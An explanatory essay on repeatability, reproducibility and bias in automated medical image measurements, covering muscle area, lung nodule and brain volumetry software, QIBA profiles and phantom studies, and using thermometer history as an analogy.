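Physicists in the early nineteenth century had to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could both read 0 °C in melting ice and 100 °C in boiling water and still disagree in between. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. To decide which was right, physicists had to know how each liquid expands with temperature, and measuring that required a thermometer already known to be right. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s without resolving this circularity.

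Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree under the same conditions, even if they differed in construction. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's *Inventing Temperature* report Regnault's results. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C.

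The test assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. The test cannot confirm that a thermometer is right, because two can agree and both be wrong. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct.

The same test works for medical scans, because precision, unlike bias, can be evaluated without knowing the true value. Precision is called repeatability when conditions stay the same and reproducibility when the scanner, hospital, operator or software changes, as the glass did in Regnault's experiment.

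### How large a change has to be

In a repeatability study, researchers scan each patient twice, close enough together that the organ should not have changed, and measure both scans. The difference d for each patient contains two random errors, so for n patients the within-subject standard deviation is

wSD = √(Σd² / 2n)

The within-subject standard deviation is the typical random error of one measurement. This error often grows with the size of the organ, in which case researchers divide it by the mean to get the within-subject coefficient of variation (wCV), a percentage.

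If nothing has changed in the patient and the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences between two measurements fall within 1.96 × √2 × wSD. This limit is the repeatability coefficient:

RC = 2.77 × wSD

With a within-subject coefficient of variation (wCV) of 5%, the repeatability coefficient is 13.9%, so only a change of more than about 14% counts as real with 95% confidence. For a kidney of 134 ml, that is 19 ml, so a rise to 145 ml could easily be measurement error. To detect growth of 3%, software would need a wCV of about 1.1%.

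Measurements made on the same patients can have very different thresholds for detecting a real change. *Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* reports repeated MRI scans of patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a type of cancer. The wCV was 2.0% and the repeatability coefficient 5% for T2, which describes how fast the tissue's signal fades. They were 23.4% and 65% for the rate at which contrast agent leaks out of blood vessels, so that rate would have to rise by about two thirds before a doctor could rule out measurement error.

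These thresholds are estimates, and those from small studies are imprecise. In the same study, the wCV for the diffusion of water through tissue was 5.8%, based on seven patients. A standard formula given by Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, puts the true figure between roughly 4% and 12%. The threshold for a real change could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

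"95% confidence" means that 5% of unchanged patients will exceed the threshold, not that 95% of the patients who exceed it have changed. Suppose a hospital follows 1,000 patients with a wCV of 5%, and an organ has grown by 20% in 50 of them. The 14% threshold would catch about 40 of the 50. It would also flag about 48 of the 950 unchanged patients, so more than half of the flagged changes would be false.

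*ESR Statement on the Validation of Imaging Biomarkers* (Alberich-Bayarri, Sourbron and colleagues, 2020) recommends a wCV below 15%. A measurement just inside that limit has a repeatability coefficient of nearly 42%. That may be precise enough to tell a very large liver from a normal one, but it is of little use for tracking a patient between scans.

### Same file and new scan

A segmentation network with fixed parameters normally gives the same result each time it processes the same file, so its wCV on that test is zero, which no human tracer can match. A second scan of the same patient produces a different file, because the number of X-ray photons reaching the detector varies at random and slightly changes the value of every voxel. The patient may also lie a few millimetres further along the table or take a deeper breath, so that the edge of the organ cuts through different voxels. The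 network may then include a voxel in the kidney that it narrowly excluded on the first scan. Texture features, which depend on the brightness of individual voxels, can change even when the outline does not.

Repeated measurements can also differ because the patient has changed. *Statistics Notes (1996)*, a short article on measurement error, attributes the differences between repeated measurements to natural variation in the subject, variation in the measurement process, or both. Two scans taken ten minutes apart leave out most of the variation in the subject, such as changes in hydration, so a threshold for detecting real change based on them may be too low for scans taken six months apart.

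A measurement can be perfectly repeatable and still have a large bias. Software that reported 134 ml for every kidney would have a wCV of zero but be useless. Less extreme software may have a constant bias and a slope other than 1, as in the model behind regression without truth. A measurement is linear if a straight line describes its relationship to the true value over the whole range of interest. Ye and colleagues note that repeated measurements cannot identify the constant bias or the slope, because neither changes between scans.

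A constant bias cancels when a doctor subtracts one measurement from another, but an error in the slope of measured volume against true volume does not. If the slope is 0.8, a kidney that grows by 10 ml appears to grow by 8 ml. A slope below 1 also shrinks scatter from real changes in the patient, such as in hydration, which makes the software look more precise than it is.

### Precise but biased: muscle area at the third lumbar vertebra

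*Technical performance of L3 skeletal muscle area (SMA) measurement on CT* (Beaumont, Khayat and colleagues, 2026) tested the precision and bias of the muscle area measurement that doctors use to diagnose sarcopenia. All four authors work for Median Technologies, an imaging company, and nobody outside the company checked the results. In their pipeline, one program finds the third lumbar vertebra, TotalSegmentator marks the muscle, and a filter removes voxels with the attenuation of fat.

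The repeatability data came from 205 patients who had a CT examination of the colon, in which patients are scanned face up and then face down, usually less than ten minutes apart. The wCV was 3.2% and the repeatability coefficient was 8.8%, so for a patient with the median muscle area of 107 cm², a change of more than about 9.4 cm² would count as real. The wCV was lower in patients with more muscle (2.7%) than in those with the least (4.0%).

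The bias test used a separate set of 100 scans from cancer patients. A technologist with over 20 years of experience traced the muscles by hand, and a radiologist reviewed the tracings. After Beaumont and colleagues had excluded five scans, the software's areas correlated with the manual ones at 0.97 but were 8.5% smaller on average, a difference of 11.3 cm². The software mostly missed parts of the thin muscles in the abdominal wall. The relationship was roughly

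manual area = 1.21 × software area − 12.8 cm²

The software measures 68 cm² when the manual area is 70 cm², and 176 cm² when the manual area is 200 cm². If a patient's manual area falls by 10 cm² between scans, the software's measurement falls by about 8.3 cm².

This bias can change a diagnosis. Suppose a woman 1.65 m tall has a manually measured area, divided by her height squared, of 41 cm²/m², which is above the cut-off of 38.9 that Pekar and colleagues use for women. On average, the software would give such a patient about 37.8, which is below the cut-off. A second scan would probably give the same wrong result and so appear to confirm the first.

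Beaumont and colleagues propose using the equation to correct the software's values and state that this leaves the wCV unchanged. Multiplying by 1.21 does leave it unchanged, but subtracting 12.8 raises it, because the subtraction lowers the mean without lowering the scatter. At the median area, the correction raises the wCV from 3.2% to nearly 3.6% and the repeatability coefficient to about 9.8%.

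Beaumont and colleagues regard their wCV as an upper bound for scans repeated in one position, because turning a patient over changes the shape of the muscles. That seems right for scans ten minutes apart, but the figure may be too low for routine follow-up. They drew on a collection of 760 patients and excluded scans that cut off part of the body, showed a tilted patient or contained a lot of the marker fluid used in colon examinations. Follow-up scans may also differ in scanner or contrast agent. The study found no significant effect of contrast, but it compared different patients in groups of 14, 50, 14 and 2, which are too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

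The technologist's repeatability can't be compared directly with the software's, because the technologist retraced the same images while the software had to measure new ones. The technologist traced 20 scans again two months later, with a wCV of 2.6%. That is lower than the software's wCV, but the software's would have been zero on the same images. A fair comparison would have the technologist trace both the face-up and the face-down scan of each patient.

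### Correlation and agreement between two programs

The muscle study's correlation of 0.97 did not reveal its 8.5% bias, nor did the high correlations for the gluteus maximus reveal a 23% gap in volume. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, propose calculating the difference between the two methods for each patient, and the mean and standard deviation of those differences. The mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations gives the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences. They tried this on 17 people who blew into two kinds of meter that record how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 and the average difference was only 2 litres per minute, but the limits of agreement ran from −80 to +76 litres per minute, which is too wide for the meters to be interchangeable.

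Bland and Altman also had each person use each meter twice, so repeat error can be separated from other causes of the disagreement. The differences between the meters had a standard deviation of 38.8 litres per minute. The repeat errors of the two meters would together produce only about 25. The remainder, about 30 after subtracting variances, must come from one meter reading consistently higher than the other in some people and lower in others. Averaging more readings from each person would not remove it.

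Dachowicz, Klug and colleagues made a similar comparison of two body composition programs in *Evaluating Consistency in CT Derived Body Composition Analysis*. They ran a program developed at the Mayo Clinic and an open-source tool called Comp2Comp on 1,132 scans, with both measuring the same slice of each scan. The Dice score for muscle was 0.957, and the areas differed by 4.3 cm² on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. Because the difference cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that the programs agreed closely on most scans and disagreed by much more on a minority. Agreement also varied with the patient's age and sex and with slice thickness.

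In routine use, each program chooses its own slice. *Impact of Algorithm-Driven Slice Selection on Body Composition Analysis*, by Klug, Dachowicz and colleagues, compared an in-house Mayo Clinic program with Comp2Comp on 2,009 series of images. The two programs chose the same slice in only 17.4% of cases. The average difference in muscle area was −0.2 cm², but the limits of agreement were about ±18 cm², twice the 9.4 cm² that Beaumont and colleagues' figures imply for a repeat scan at the median area. If a hospital switched programs between two scans, a patient could therefore appear to lose a sixth of their muscle without any real change.

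Klug and colleagues nevertheless call the agreement on muscle excellent, because the intraclass correlation coefficient was 0.983. This coefficient is the share of total variance due to real differences between patients, so it depends on how much the patients vary. If the two programs are equally precise, limits of ±18 cm² imply an error of about 6.6 cm² per measurement. In a group of similar patients whose muscle areas had a standard deviation of 15 cm², the same error would give a coefficient of only 0.84.

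Agreement failed more clearly for fat between the muscles, where the coefficient was 0.595 and one program's areas were 16.4 cm² larger on average. Dachowicz and colleagues had found an average difference of only 1.2 cm² for this tissue when both programs used the same slice. The choice of slice can hardly explain the larger difference, since the average muscle area barely changed. More likely, the programs or versions in the second comparison separated muscle from fat differently.

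*Enhanced muscle and fat segmentation for CT-based body composition analysis* (Hou, Mathai and colleagues, 2024) compared TotalSegmentator with a program developed at the US National Institutes of Health. Hou and colleagues ran both on 900 series of images in which medical residents and students had corrected computer-drawn outlines on every fifth slice. For muscle volume, the squared correlations with these outlines were 0.97 for TotalSegmentator and 0.99 for the other program, but the biases were about 500 and 250 cubic centimetres respectively. Hou and colleagues call their own program's bias minimal, which is hard to reconcile with its size.

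For the fat under the skin, which program is better depends on the statistic used. Both programs had a squared correlation of 0.99. The in-house program had a higher Dice score than TotalSegmentator, 0.838 against 0.808, but its bias was about 200 cubic centimetres, while TotalSegmentator's was close to zero. A researcher might therefore choose the in-house program to locate the fat and TotalSegmentator to measure the total amount.

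### From statistics to published claims

A doctor reading a scan report needs to know how large a change must be to exceed measurement error, but few hospitals run their own repeatability studies. In 2007 the Radiological Society of North America set up the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), with the stated mission of reducing variability "across devices, sites, patients, and time". QIBA published documents called Profiles. Each Profile gives a numerical claim about a measurement's performance and lists the requirements that the scanner, software and staff must meet for the claim to hold.

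QIBA's *CT Tumor Volume Change for Advanced Disease (CTV-AD)* (2022) covers lung tumours. For tumours 10 to 34 mm across, it gives a wCV of 14.1%. Multiplying this by 2.77 gives a threshold of 39%, above which it claims that a measured change in volume is real with 95% confidence. The threshold is 29% for tumours of 35 to 49 mm and 24% for those of 50 to 100 mm. All three thresholds are well below the change that trials usually require for progression, which under the standard criteria is a 20% increase in diameter, or 73% more volume for a sphere.

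The claim holds only if the same radiologist and the same software measure both scans. If either has changed, the radiologist must measure the first scan again. QIBA's estimates of the smallest detectable change show why:

| What differs between the two scans | Tumour of 10–34 mm | Tumour over 50 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 8% |
| Scanner model | 39% | 24% |
| Scanner model and software | 80% | 43% |
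| Scanner model and radiologist | 120% | 24% |
| Scanner model, software and radiologist | 139% | 43% |

In the worst case, a doubling in a small tumour's volume could be indistinguishable from measurement error. These numbers are rougher than they look, because QIBA derived them by adding variances from several studies, some on phantoms, and says it has not tested the assumption that the variances are additive. It also describes its claims as a hypothesis that studies following the full requirements have yet to confirm.

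The thresholds are also the same for growth and shrinkage, which is questionable when errors are large. *The QIBA Profile for FDG PET/CT as an Imaging Biomarker (2020)* sets separate thresholds for rises and falls in tumours' uptake of a radioactive sugar, a measurement with a wCV of 10% to 12%. It counts a rise of 39% or a fall of 28% as real. These changes are equivalent, because a value that rises by 39% has to fall by 28% to return to where it started. If errors in tumour volume are also proportional to the value measured, a wCV of 14.1% gives thresholds of about +48% and −32%. The published figure of 39% would then be too lenient for growth and too strict for shrinkage.

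QIBA's Profiles also limit bias. Software that measures tumour volume is allowed an overall bias of up to 6.6% if its repeatability coefficient is 5%, but no bias if the coefficient is 15%. This follows the logic of adding variance to squared bias, so less precise software is allowed less bias. Checking bias requires objects of known volume, because repeated scans of patients don't show the true volume.

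Few measurements got far through this process, and by 2020 none had reached the final stage, which requires clinical validation (Alberich-Bayarri et al., 2020). Morton reports in *RSNA changes tack on quantitative imaging efforts* that RSNA's board decided to restructure QIBA after a review in 2022 and 2023. Its replacement, the Quantitative Imaging Committee (QUIC), was due to take over on 22 December 2023. According to RSNA (2023), administrative support for QIBA's existing committees would end that day, but they could continue independently and submit Profiles for endorsement. QUIC would oversee only one to three measurements itself and concentrate on getting hospitals and trials to use the Profiles.

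In November 2025 a separate nonprofit, the Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition (QMIC), took up the broader work. Carey reports in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* that it has more than 300 volunteers in 15 committees, covering CT, MRI, ultrasound and nuclear imaging. Its leaders want imaging to adopt the kind of quality control that clinical laboratories use for blood tests, with guidelines covering the process from the scanner to the final number. They also want manufacturers to build compliant settings into their machines. Gudrun Zahlmann, a co-president, says this would require manufacturers to disclose and standardise parameters, including some in proprietary reconstruction algorithms. If a manufacturer changes such an algorithm between a patient's two scans, an organ can appear to grow or shrink even though neither the patient nor the measuring software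 has changed.

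## Automated volumes of the brain and of lung nodules

In lung cancer screening, a small change in a nodule's volume can matter a lot. Between 22% and 51% of people screened have nodules that turn out to be false alarms, according to *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis* (Guedes Pinto, Penha and colleagues, 2023). Growth is one of the best signs that a small nodule is cancer, so radiologists scan the patient again after some months and compare the two measurements.

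### A growth of 0.4 mm

A sphere's volume rises with the cube of its diameter. The cube root of 1.25 is 1.077, so a nodule that gains 25% in volume becomes only 7.7% wider. A 5 mm nodule would grow to 5.4 mm, an increase of less than the width of a typical voxel.

A radiologist measuring with on-screen calipers cannot reliably detect slight growth in a small lung nodule. Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, assume a repeatability coefficient (the change that measurement error alone will rarely exceed) of 1.5 mm for diameters measured by one reader. A 5 mm nodule must therefore reach 6.5 mm, or 2.2 times its original volume, before the reader can be confident that it has grown. Averaging three perpendicular diameters would lower the coefficient to about 0.9 mm if their errors were independent, but the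 nodule's volume would still have to grow by about 60%.

Software does better because it uses the whole surface of the nodule. With voxels 0.7 mm on each side, a 5 mm nodule fills about 190 voxels, and 25% growth in volume adds nearly 50 more. A diameter depends on where the reader places two points, whereas a volume depends on well over a hundred voxels around the edge, whose errors partly cancel. Volume also captures growth along the length of the body, which two-dimensional diameters can miss, as *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT* notes.

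### Repeat scans of nodules

Many screening protocols count a 25% increase in volume as growth. The figure comes from "coffee-break" studies, in which patients get off the scanner table and have a second scan the same day. Those studies mostly measured metastases, which tend to be rounder and smoother than the nodules found in screening. In *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry* (2021), Bartlett, Kemp and colleagues repeated the experiment with small nodules in people with no known cancer. They scanned 45 adults twice, 2 to 13 minutes apart, and measured 100 nodules with an average volume of 81 mm³. The limits of agreement ran from −16.4% to +14.6%, although the largest single difference was about 33%. A second radiologist remeasured the first scans and got identical volumes for 95 of the 100 nodules, so nearly all the error came from the scan and the software.

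Bartlett and colleagues suggest that growth of 15% may therefore be real and may justify closer follow-up. This holds only if the software is as precise elsewhere as it was in their hospital, where they used one scanner and one program. If the limits are ±15%, about 25 of 1,000 unchanged nodules will appear to grow by more than 15%, compared with about 120 if the limits are ±25%, as in the older studies.

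Guedes Pinto and colleagues' review of 137 studies shows how much the limits can vary. When researchers ran six programs on the same metastases, the limits ranged from ±13% to ±21%. In another study, they were about ±12% for nodules that the software had outlined completely, but −27% to +30% for the rest. In patients with emphysema, nodule volumes measured with full and with emptied lungs differed by −24% to +39%. Only 16 of the 137 studies reported their results in a way that showed whether a factor could lead a doctor to diagnose growth wrongly.

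Prokop and colleagues assume a repeatability coefficient of 15% for well-outlined nodules. Like QIBA, they require hospitals that change software to remeasure the earlier scan. If the outline is off from the nodule's size by more than about 20% and nobody can correct it, the radiologist measures with calipers instead. They know of no repeatability data for subsolid nodules, which are partly or wholly hazy on CT, so the 15% figure has direct support only for solid nodules.

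### Volume doubling time

Most lung tumours grow exponentially, so radiologists express growth as the time a nodule takes to double in volume. If the volume is V₀ on the first scan and V after t days, then

volume doubling time = t × log 2 / log(V/V₀)

A nodule that grows from 80 to 100 mm³ in 90 days has a doubling time of 90 × 0.693/0.223, or 280 days.

Measurement error makes that estimate very uncertain. With a repeatability coefficient of 15%, the true ratio of the volumes could be from about 1.09 to 1.44 instead of 1.25, which puts the doubling time between about 170 and 750 days. If the nodule doubles every 280 days and the radiologist waits a year, it will have reached about 2.5 times its original volume. The same error then gives a doubling time of 240 to 330 days. Waiting makes the estimate more precise but gives a cancer more time to spread.

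The Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial made volume and doubling time central to screening. Its radiologists put doubtful nodules in an indeterminate category and scanned them again before deciding on further tests. Of nodules up to 100 mm³, 0.4% were cancer, compared with 16.9% of those above 300 mm³. For growing nodules between those sizes, *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol of the Australian National Lung Cancer Screening Program* gives the probability of cancer as 9.9% if the doubling time was 400 days or less, 4% if it was 400 to 600 days, and 0.8% if it was longer. The 280-day nodule's range of 170 to 750 days covers all three bands.

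*Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe* compares NELSON with an American trial, the NLST, which treated any nodule of 4 mm or more as suspicious. In the NLST, 27% of people had a positive first scan and 3.8% of the positive results were correct. In NELSON, the figures were 2.6% and 36%. Part of the gap arises because NELSON did not count indeterminate results as positive, although people with those results still had to return for another scan. *Clinical Scores, Biomarkers and IT Tools in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that after ten years, lung cancer deaths in NELSON were 24% lower with screening than without it. This supports the programme as a whole, but it cannot show how much the volume measurements contributed, because the comparison group had no screening.

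A single doubling-time cut-off of 400 days works badly at short intervals. A nodule with that doubling time grows by only 17% in three months, which is within the measurement error of older software. Prokop and colleagues therefore count growth as substantial if the doubling time is under 250 days at three months, 400 at six months or 500 at a year. These thresholds correspond to volume increases of about 29%, 37% and 66%, all well above the measurement error they assume.

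The drawback is that the first follow-up scan misses slower cancers. In Korean data that Prokop and colleagues cite, malignant solid nodules had a median doubling time of 248 days, so about half of such cancers would pass the three-month test and have to wait for a later scan. More precise software would not solve this, because some cancers do grow slowly. *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules* followed 115 nodules, 26 of them cancers. A cut-off of 600 days identified only 16 of the cancers and flagged about 12% of the other nodules, while a cut-off of 200 days identified only 8 cancers and flagged no benign nodules.

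### Yearly brain loss and measurement error

The brain changes in volume much more slowly than a malignant nodule does. As rough figures, the whole brain loses a few tenths of a percent a year in healthy older adults, 0.5% to 1% in multiple sclerosis and perhaps 2% in Alzheimer's disease. The hippocampus, a small structure important for memory, loses around 1% to 1.5% a year in healthy ageing and 4% to 5% in Alzheimer's disease.

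Dividing these losses by 2.77 gives the largest within-subject coefficient of variation (wCV) at which one year's change would exceed the repeatability coefficient. For a hippocampus shrinking by 4.5% a year, this limit is 1.6%. For a patient with multiple sclerosis whose brain shrinks by 0.7% a year, it is 0.25%, and for a healthy person losing 0.3%, about 0.1%. Waiting three years roughly triples the loss and therefore the tolerable error.

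Some programs reduce the error by aligning the two scans and measuring the change between them directly, instead of subtracting one volume from the other. That helps only if the scans were taken in a similar way. The vendor of icobrain ms, a program for multiple sclerosis, requires the same scanner and protocol for comparisons over time (Mendelsohn, Pemberton and colleagues, 2022, *Commercial volumetric MRI reporting tools in multiple sclerosis*).

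Scanner settings can affect how much measured brain volumes differ between scans made minutes apart. Buchert, Suppa and colleagues (2025), in *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control*, studied 446 scans of one healthy middle-aged man, made on 96 scanners at 76 sites over 32 months. In each session he had at least two scans in a row without leaving the table, and the developers of 18 programs measured the volume of his hippocampus on every scan. The researchers classed a combination of scanner and settings as poor if the variation in volume within a session, averaged across the programs, was unusually large. About 22% of combinations were poor. A simple rule based on the width of the scanned field and the contrast between grey and white matter reduced that share to 12%, but also rejected 15% of the good combinations.

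Buchert and colleagues defined "poor" relative to the other sessions, not by the size of change a doctor needs to detect, so a hospital cannot use the 22% to judge how many settings are too imprecise for patients. The man also stayed in the same position throughout each session, so the results leave out some of the variation between ordinary follow-up scans.

### The same scan on another computer

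Software can add variation even when the scan file is identical. In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) processed 30 scans with three versions of FreeSurfer, a free program that many researchers use to measure the brain. They used Macintosh and Hewlett-Packard computers and two Macintosh operating systems. Repeating the analysis on the same computer gave exactly the same volumes. Switching from either older version to version 5.0.0 changed the volumes by 8.8% on average, and switching to another type of computer or operating system changed them by about 3% to 4%.

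These averages cover about 180 structures, some so small that a few voxels make a large percentage difference. Changing the computer shifted measurements in both directions, and the shifts nearly cancelled across structures, so they behaved more like random error than bias. The effects of the new version were partly systematic. Gronenschild and colleagues note that the differences were similar in size to effects reported in studies of neurodegenerative disease, and they advise researchers not to change version, computer or operating system during a study.

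The versions they tested date from 2009 and 2010, but newer commercial programs disagree by more. Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry*, ran four of them on the same MRI scans of 47 patients with tremor. The average volumes, in millilitres, were:

| Program | Hippocampus (both sides) | Temporal lobes | Parietal lobes | Frontal lobes |
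|---|---|---|---|---|
| icobrain dm | 9.3 | 140 | 146 | 228 |
| Pixyl | 8.2 | 113 | 124 | 166 |
| Neurophet AQUA | 7.5 | 102 | 102 | 161 |
| mdbrain | 7.2 | 129 | 91 | 162 |

A patient whose hospital switched from icobrain dm to mdbrain would appear to lose 23% of the hippocampus, about as much as a patient with Alzheimer's disease typically loses in five years. No single conversion factor would correct such differences between programs. Compared with Neurophet AQUA, mdbrain gives temporal lobes that are 27% larger and parietal lobes that are 11% smaller, which suggests that the two programs draw the borders between lobes in different places. Saltarelli and colleagues had no independent reference, so they could not tell which program was most accurate.

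The study concludes that the programs largely preserve the ranking of patients, but its results for the hippocampus give only limited support for this. The intraclass correlation coefficient between individual programs was 0.49, even though the form used ignores any constant difference between them. If that is the typical correlation between two programs and the volumes follow a normal distribution, two programs would put a random pair of patients in the same order about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. The study also reports a coefficient of 0.79, but that is for the average of all four programs, and few hospitals would buy all four. Agreement was much better for the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, with a coefficient of 0.92.

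### What vendors have published

Radiologists choosing a program to measure brain volumes often have little published evidence to guide them. *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools for dementia* (Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for every product with regulatory clearance that compared a patient's brain volumes with those of healthy people. The search found 17. Eleven of the companies had published some technical validation, such as repeat scans or a comparison with manual tracing, but only four had published a clinical validation in patients with dementia. The review also accepted comparisons with other software, including FreeSurfer, as technical validation. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, given how much FreeSurfer's own volumes changed between versions.

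Mendelsohn and colleagues used the same method for multiple sclerosis a year later. Of ten companies, six had published technical validation and four had compared their results with clinical measures such as disability. Only one had tested its product with the doctors who would use it.

In the more recent *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) identified 24 AI devices for dementia that FDA had cleared or approved between 2015 and 2024. About four fifths of them measured brain volumes. FDA's public summaries gave validation data for 2 of the 24, and journal articles did so for 10. Companies may hold unpublished tests, so these counts measure what a buyer can check rather than how accurate the products are.

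Some clinical studies have appeared since the 2021 review. Rudolph et al. (2024) found that automated volumes helped radiologists at several levels of experience diagnose Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia more accurately. Calloni, Diena and colleagues (2026) reported in *MRI approach to the patient with suspected dementia* that radiologists' visual ratings of shrinkage were more sensitive but less specific than automated measurements.

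### Body volumes in UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, offers far more scans than most vendors have. Nowak, Nunez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated volumetric MRI quantification of body fat and skeletal muscle*, applied a new automated method to 4,905 participants who had each had two whole-body MRI scans. They checked its accuracy against fat and muscle traced by hand on a separate set of scans from 100 participants. The automated volumes agreed closely with the tracings, with intraclass correlation coefficients of at least 0.96, coefficients of variation of at most 3.8% and no substantial bias. In the larger group they compared methods with one another and found, for example, that muscle area on a single slice had a rank correlation of 0.95 with muscle volume.

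Neither comparison measures how much the volumes vary when nothing in the body has changed. The 3.8% is the difference between the software and the tracer, so multiplying it by 2.77 would not give a threshold for real change.

A follow-on study using the same method, *Weight-related changes in MRI-derived measures of body composition and liver steatosis*, gives a rough upper limit on measurement error. Among 1,172 people whose weight stayed stable over about three years and who took no medication for high blood pressure, abdominal muscle volume fell by 1.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3%. That scatter includes real differences between people as well as two measurement errors, so the error of one measurement is probably no more than 3.3/√2, or 2.3%. For the psoas, a muscle beside the spine that the researchers measured on a single slice, the standard deviation was 16%, so the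 error could be as high as 11%.

The psoas result suggests that volumes and single-slice areas, which Nowak and colleagues describe as interchangeable, may be so for ranking people on one occasion but not for following one person over time. Volume is more stable, but it still varies in people whose weight does not change. About 95% of the weight-stable group would fall between a loss of 7.7% and a gain of 5.3%, while people who lost 10% to 15% of their weight lost 4.1% of their abdominal muscle on average. Researchers can detect that average loss in a group, but a doctor could not attribute a 4% fall in one patient to the diet.

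### A patient's percentile

A hippocampal volume of 6.5 ml means little to most doctors, so brain programs usually convert it to a percentile among healthy people of the same age. This can also reduce disagreement between programs. If one program measures every hippocampus as 25% larger than another does, but each vendor measured its healthy group with its own program, the difference cancels out and the patient's percentile is the same.

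A patient's percentile depends on which healthy people the vendor chose for comparison. Suppose one vendor's healthy group has an average volume of 7.5 ml with a standard deviation of 0.75 ml. A patient with 6.5 ml is at the 9th percentile. If a second vendor recruited especially healthy volunteers, with an average of 7.8 ml and the same standard deviation, the same patient would be at the 4th. If a third vendor's group averaged 7.5 ml but was scanned on many different machines, which raised the standard deviation to 0.9 ml, the patient would be at the 13th. A hospital that investigates anyone below the 5th percentile would investigate this patient only if it used the second vendor's product.

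Mendelsohn and colleagues found that vendors' reference groups for brain volumes ranged from 620 to 8,000 people. Most vendors that gave details mixed scanners from several manufacturers, but one used a single scanner and protocol for its reference group and calibrated each customer's scanner with 30 healthy scans. The choice of reference group also matters outside the brain. RSNA's *AI Model Analyses Body Composition to Predict Health Risks* describes fat and muscle scores, adjusted for age, sex and height, from 66,608 participants in UK Biobank and a German cohort. People who volunteer for such studies tend to be healthier than average, so an ordinary patient may look worse against them than against the general population.

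Percentiles also cannot correct for programs that rank patients differently. If the correlation between two programs is 0.49, patients at the 5th percentile on one would average about the 21st on the other, and individual patients could fall almost anywhere from the 1st to the 82nd. If the correlation were 0.72, the upper limit of Saltarelli and colleagues' confidence interval, the average would be about the 12th. These estimates are based on unadjusted volumes in a small group. Saltarelli and colleagues did not compare percentiles, because the programs did not consistently provide them.

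Healthy people can have low percentiles too. By definition, 5% of the reference group are below the 5th percentile for any one structure. If a report listed 20 structures whose volumes varied independently, 64% of healthy people would have at least one structure below its 5th percentile. Brain volumes are correlated, so the real share is lower, but a report with many regions will still flag many healthy brains.

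A normal percentile can also hide a real loss. In the first reference group above, someone at the 90th percentile has a hippocampus of about 8.5 ml. After losing 15% of it, that person would be at the 34th percentile, which looks normal on a single report. Detecting the loss would require an earlier scan measured with the same program.

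## Phantoms and simulated scans with known answers

Saltarelli and colleagues had no true volumes to compare with the four brain programs' measurements. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring phantoms, whose properties they know. Some phantoms are vials of liquid, and others are computer-simulated patients.

### From vials of liquid to virtual patients

The simplest physical phantoms contain materials whose properties a laboratory can measure separately. *Open-source quality assurance for multi-parametric MRI* (Korte, Norris and colleagues, 2025) describes one for diffusion MRI, which measures how freely water moves through tissue. It holds 13 vials of water mixed with up to 50% of a polymer that slows diffusion. An ice bath keeps the vials near 0 °C, because diffusion also depends on temperature. The manufacturer supplies a reference value for each vial. But the vials do not move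 with breathing as organs do, and they lack the irregular borders that make organs hard to outline.

Body-like phantoms add some anatomy. Lungman, a commercial chest model, has ribs, a heart and branching vessels, and researchers fix artificial nodules of known size and density between the vessels. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality* notes that the airways stop at the first branching and that air fills the rest of the lungs. In a patient, spongy tissue and fine vessels surround a nodule, so its edge is harder to find than in the phantom.

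Phantoms can also contain biological material. Gennaro, Zanardo and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom studies in medical imaging (PSMI)*, mention animal organs and kiwifruit, which researchers have used to model the human prostate. Animal organs resemble human tissue more closely than plastic does, but they decay and no two are the same, so another hospital cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

A digital reference object is an image file generated from a formula, so its true values are known exactly. *Partial volume effect on kidney stones and lung nodules in CT imaging* used simulated spheres to study voxels partly inside a nodule and partly outside it. With voxels about 0.7 mm wide and a cut-off of −500 HU, the measured volume was 25% too low for a sphere 1.4 mm across, but less than 2% too low for one 5.5 mm across. Developers of radiomics software also use a digital phantom to check that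 their code computes a formula correctly. These tests isolate errors in the arithmetic but leave out most of what happens in a scanner and a patient.

Researchers can also insert an artificial lesion into a real patient's scan. They know the lesion's size and density exactly, and the surrounding anatomy is real. However, the scan lacks the changes that a real tumour often causes in the tissue around it.

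*Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) describes virtual imaging trials, in which researchers create a population of digital patients, simulate the physics of the scanner to produce raw data for each patient, run the measurement software, and compare its results with the values they assigned to the digital patients. They can scan the same digital patient on any number of simulated scanners without exposing anyone to radiation.

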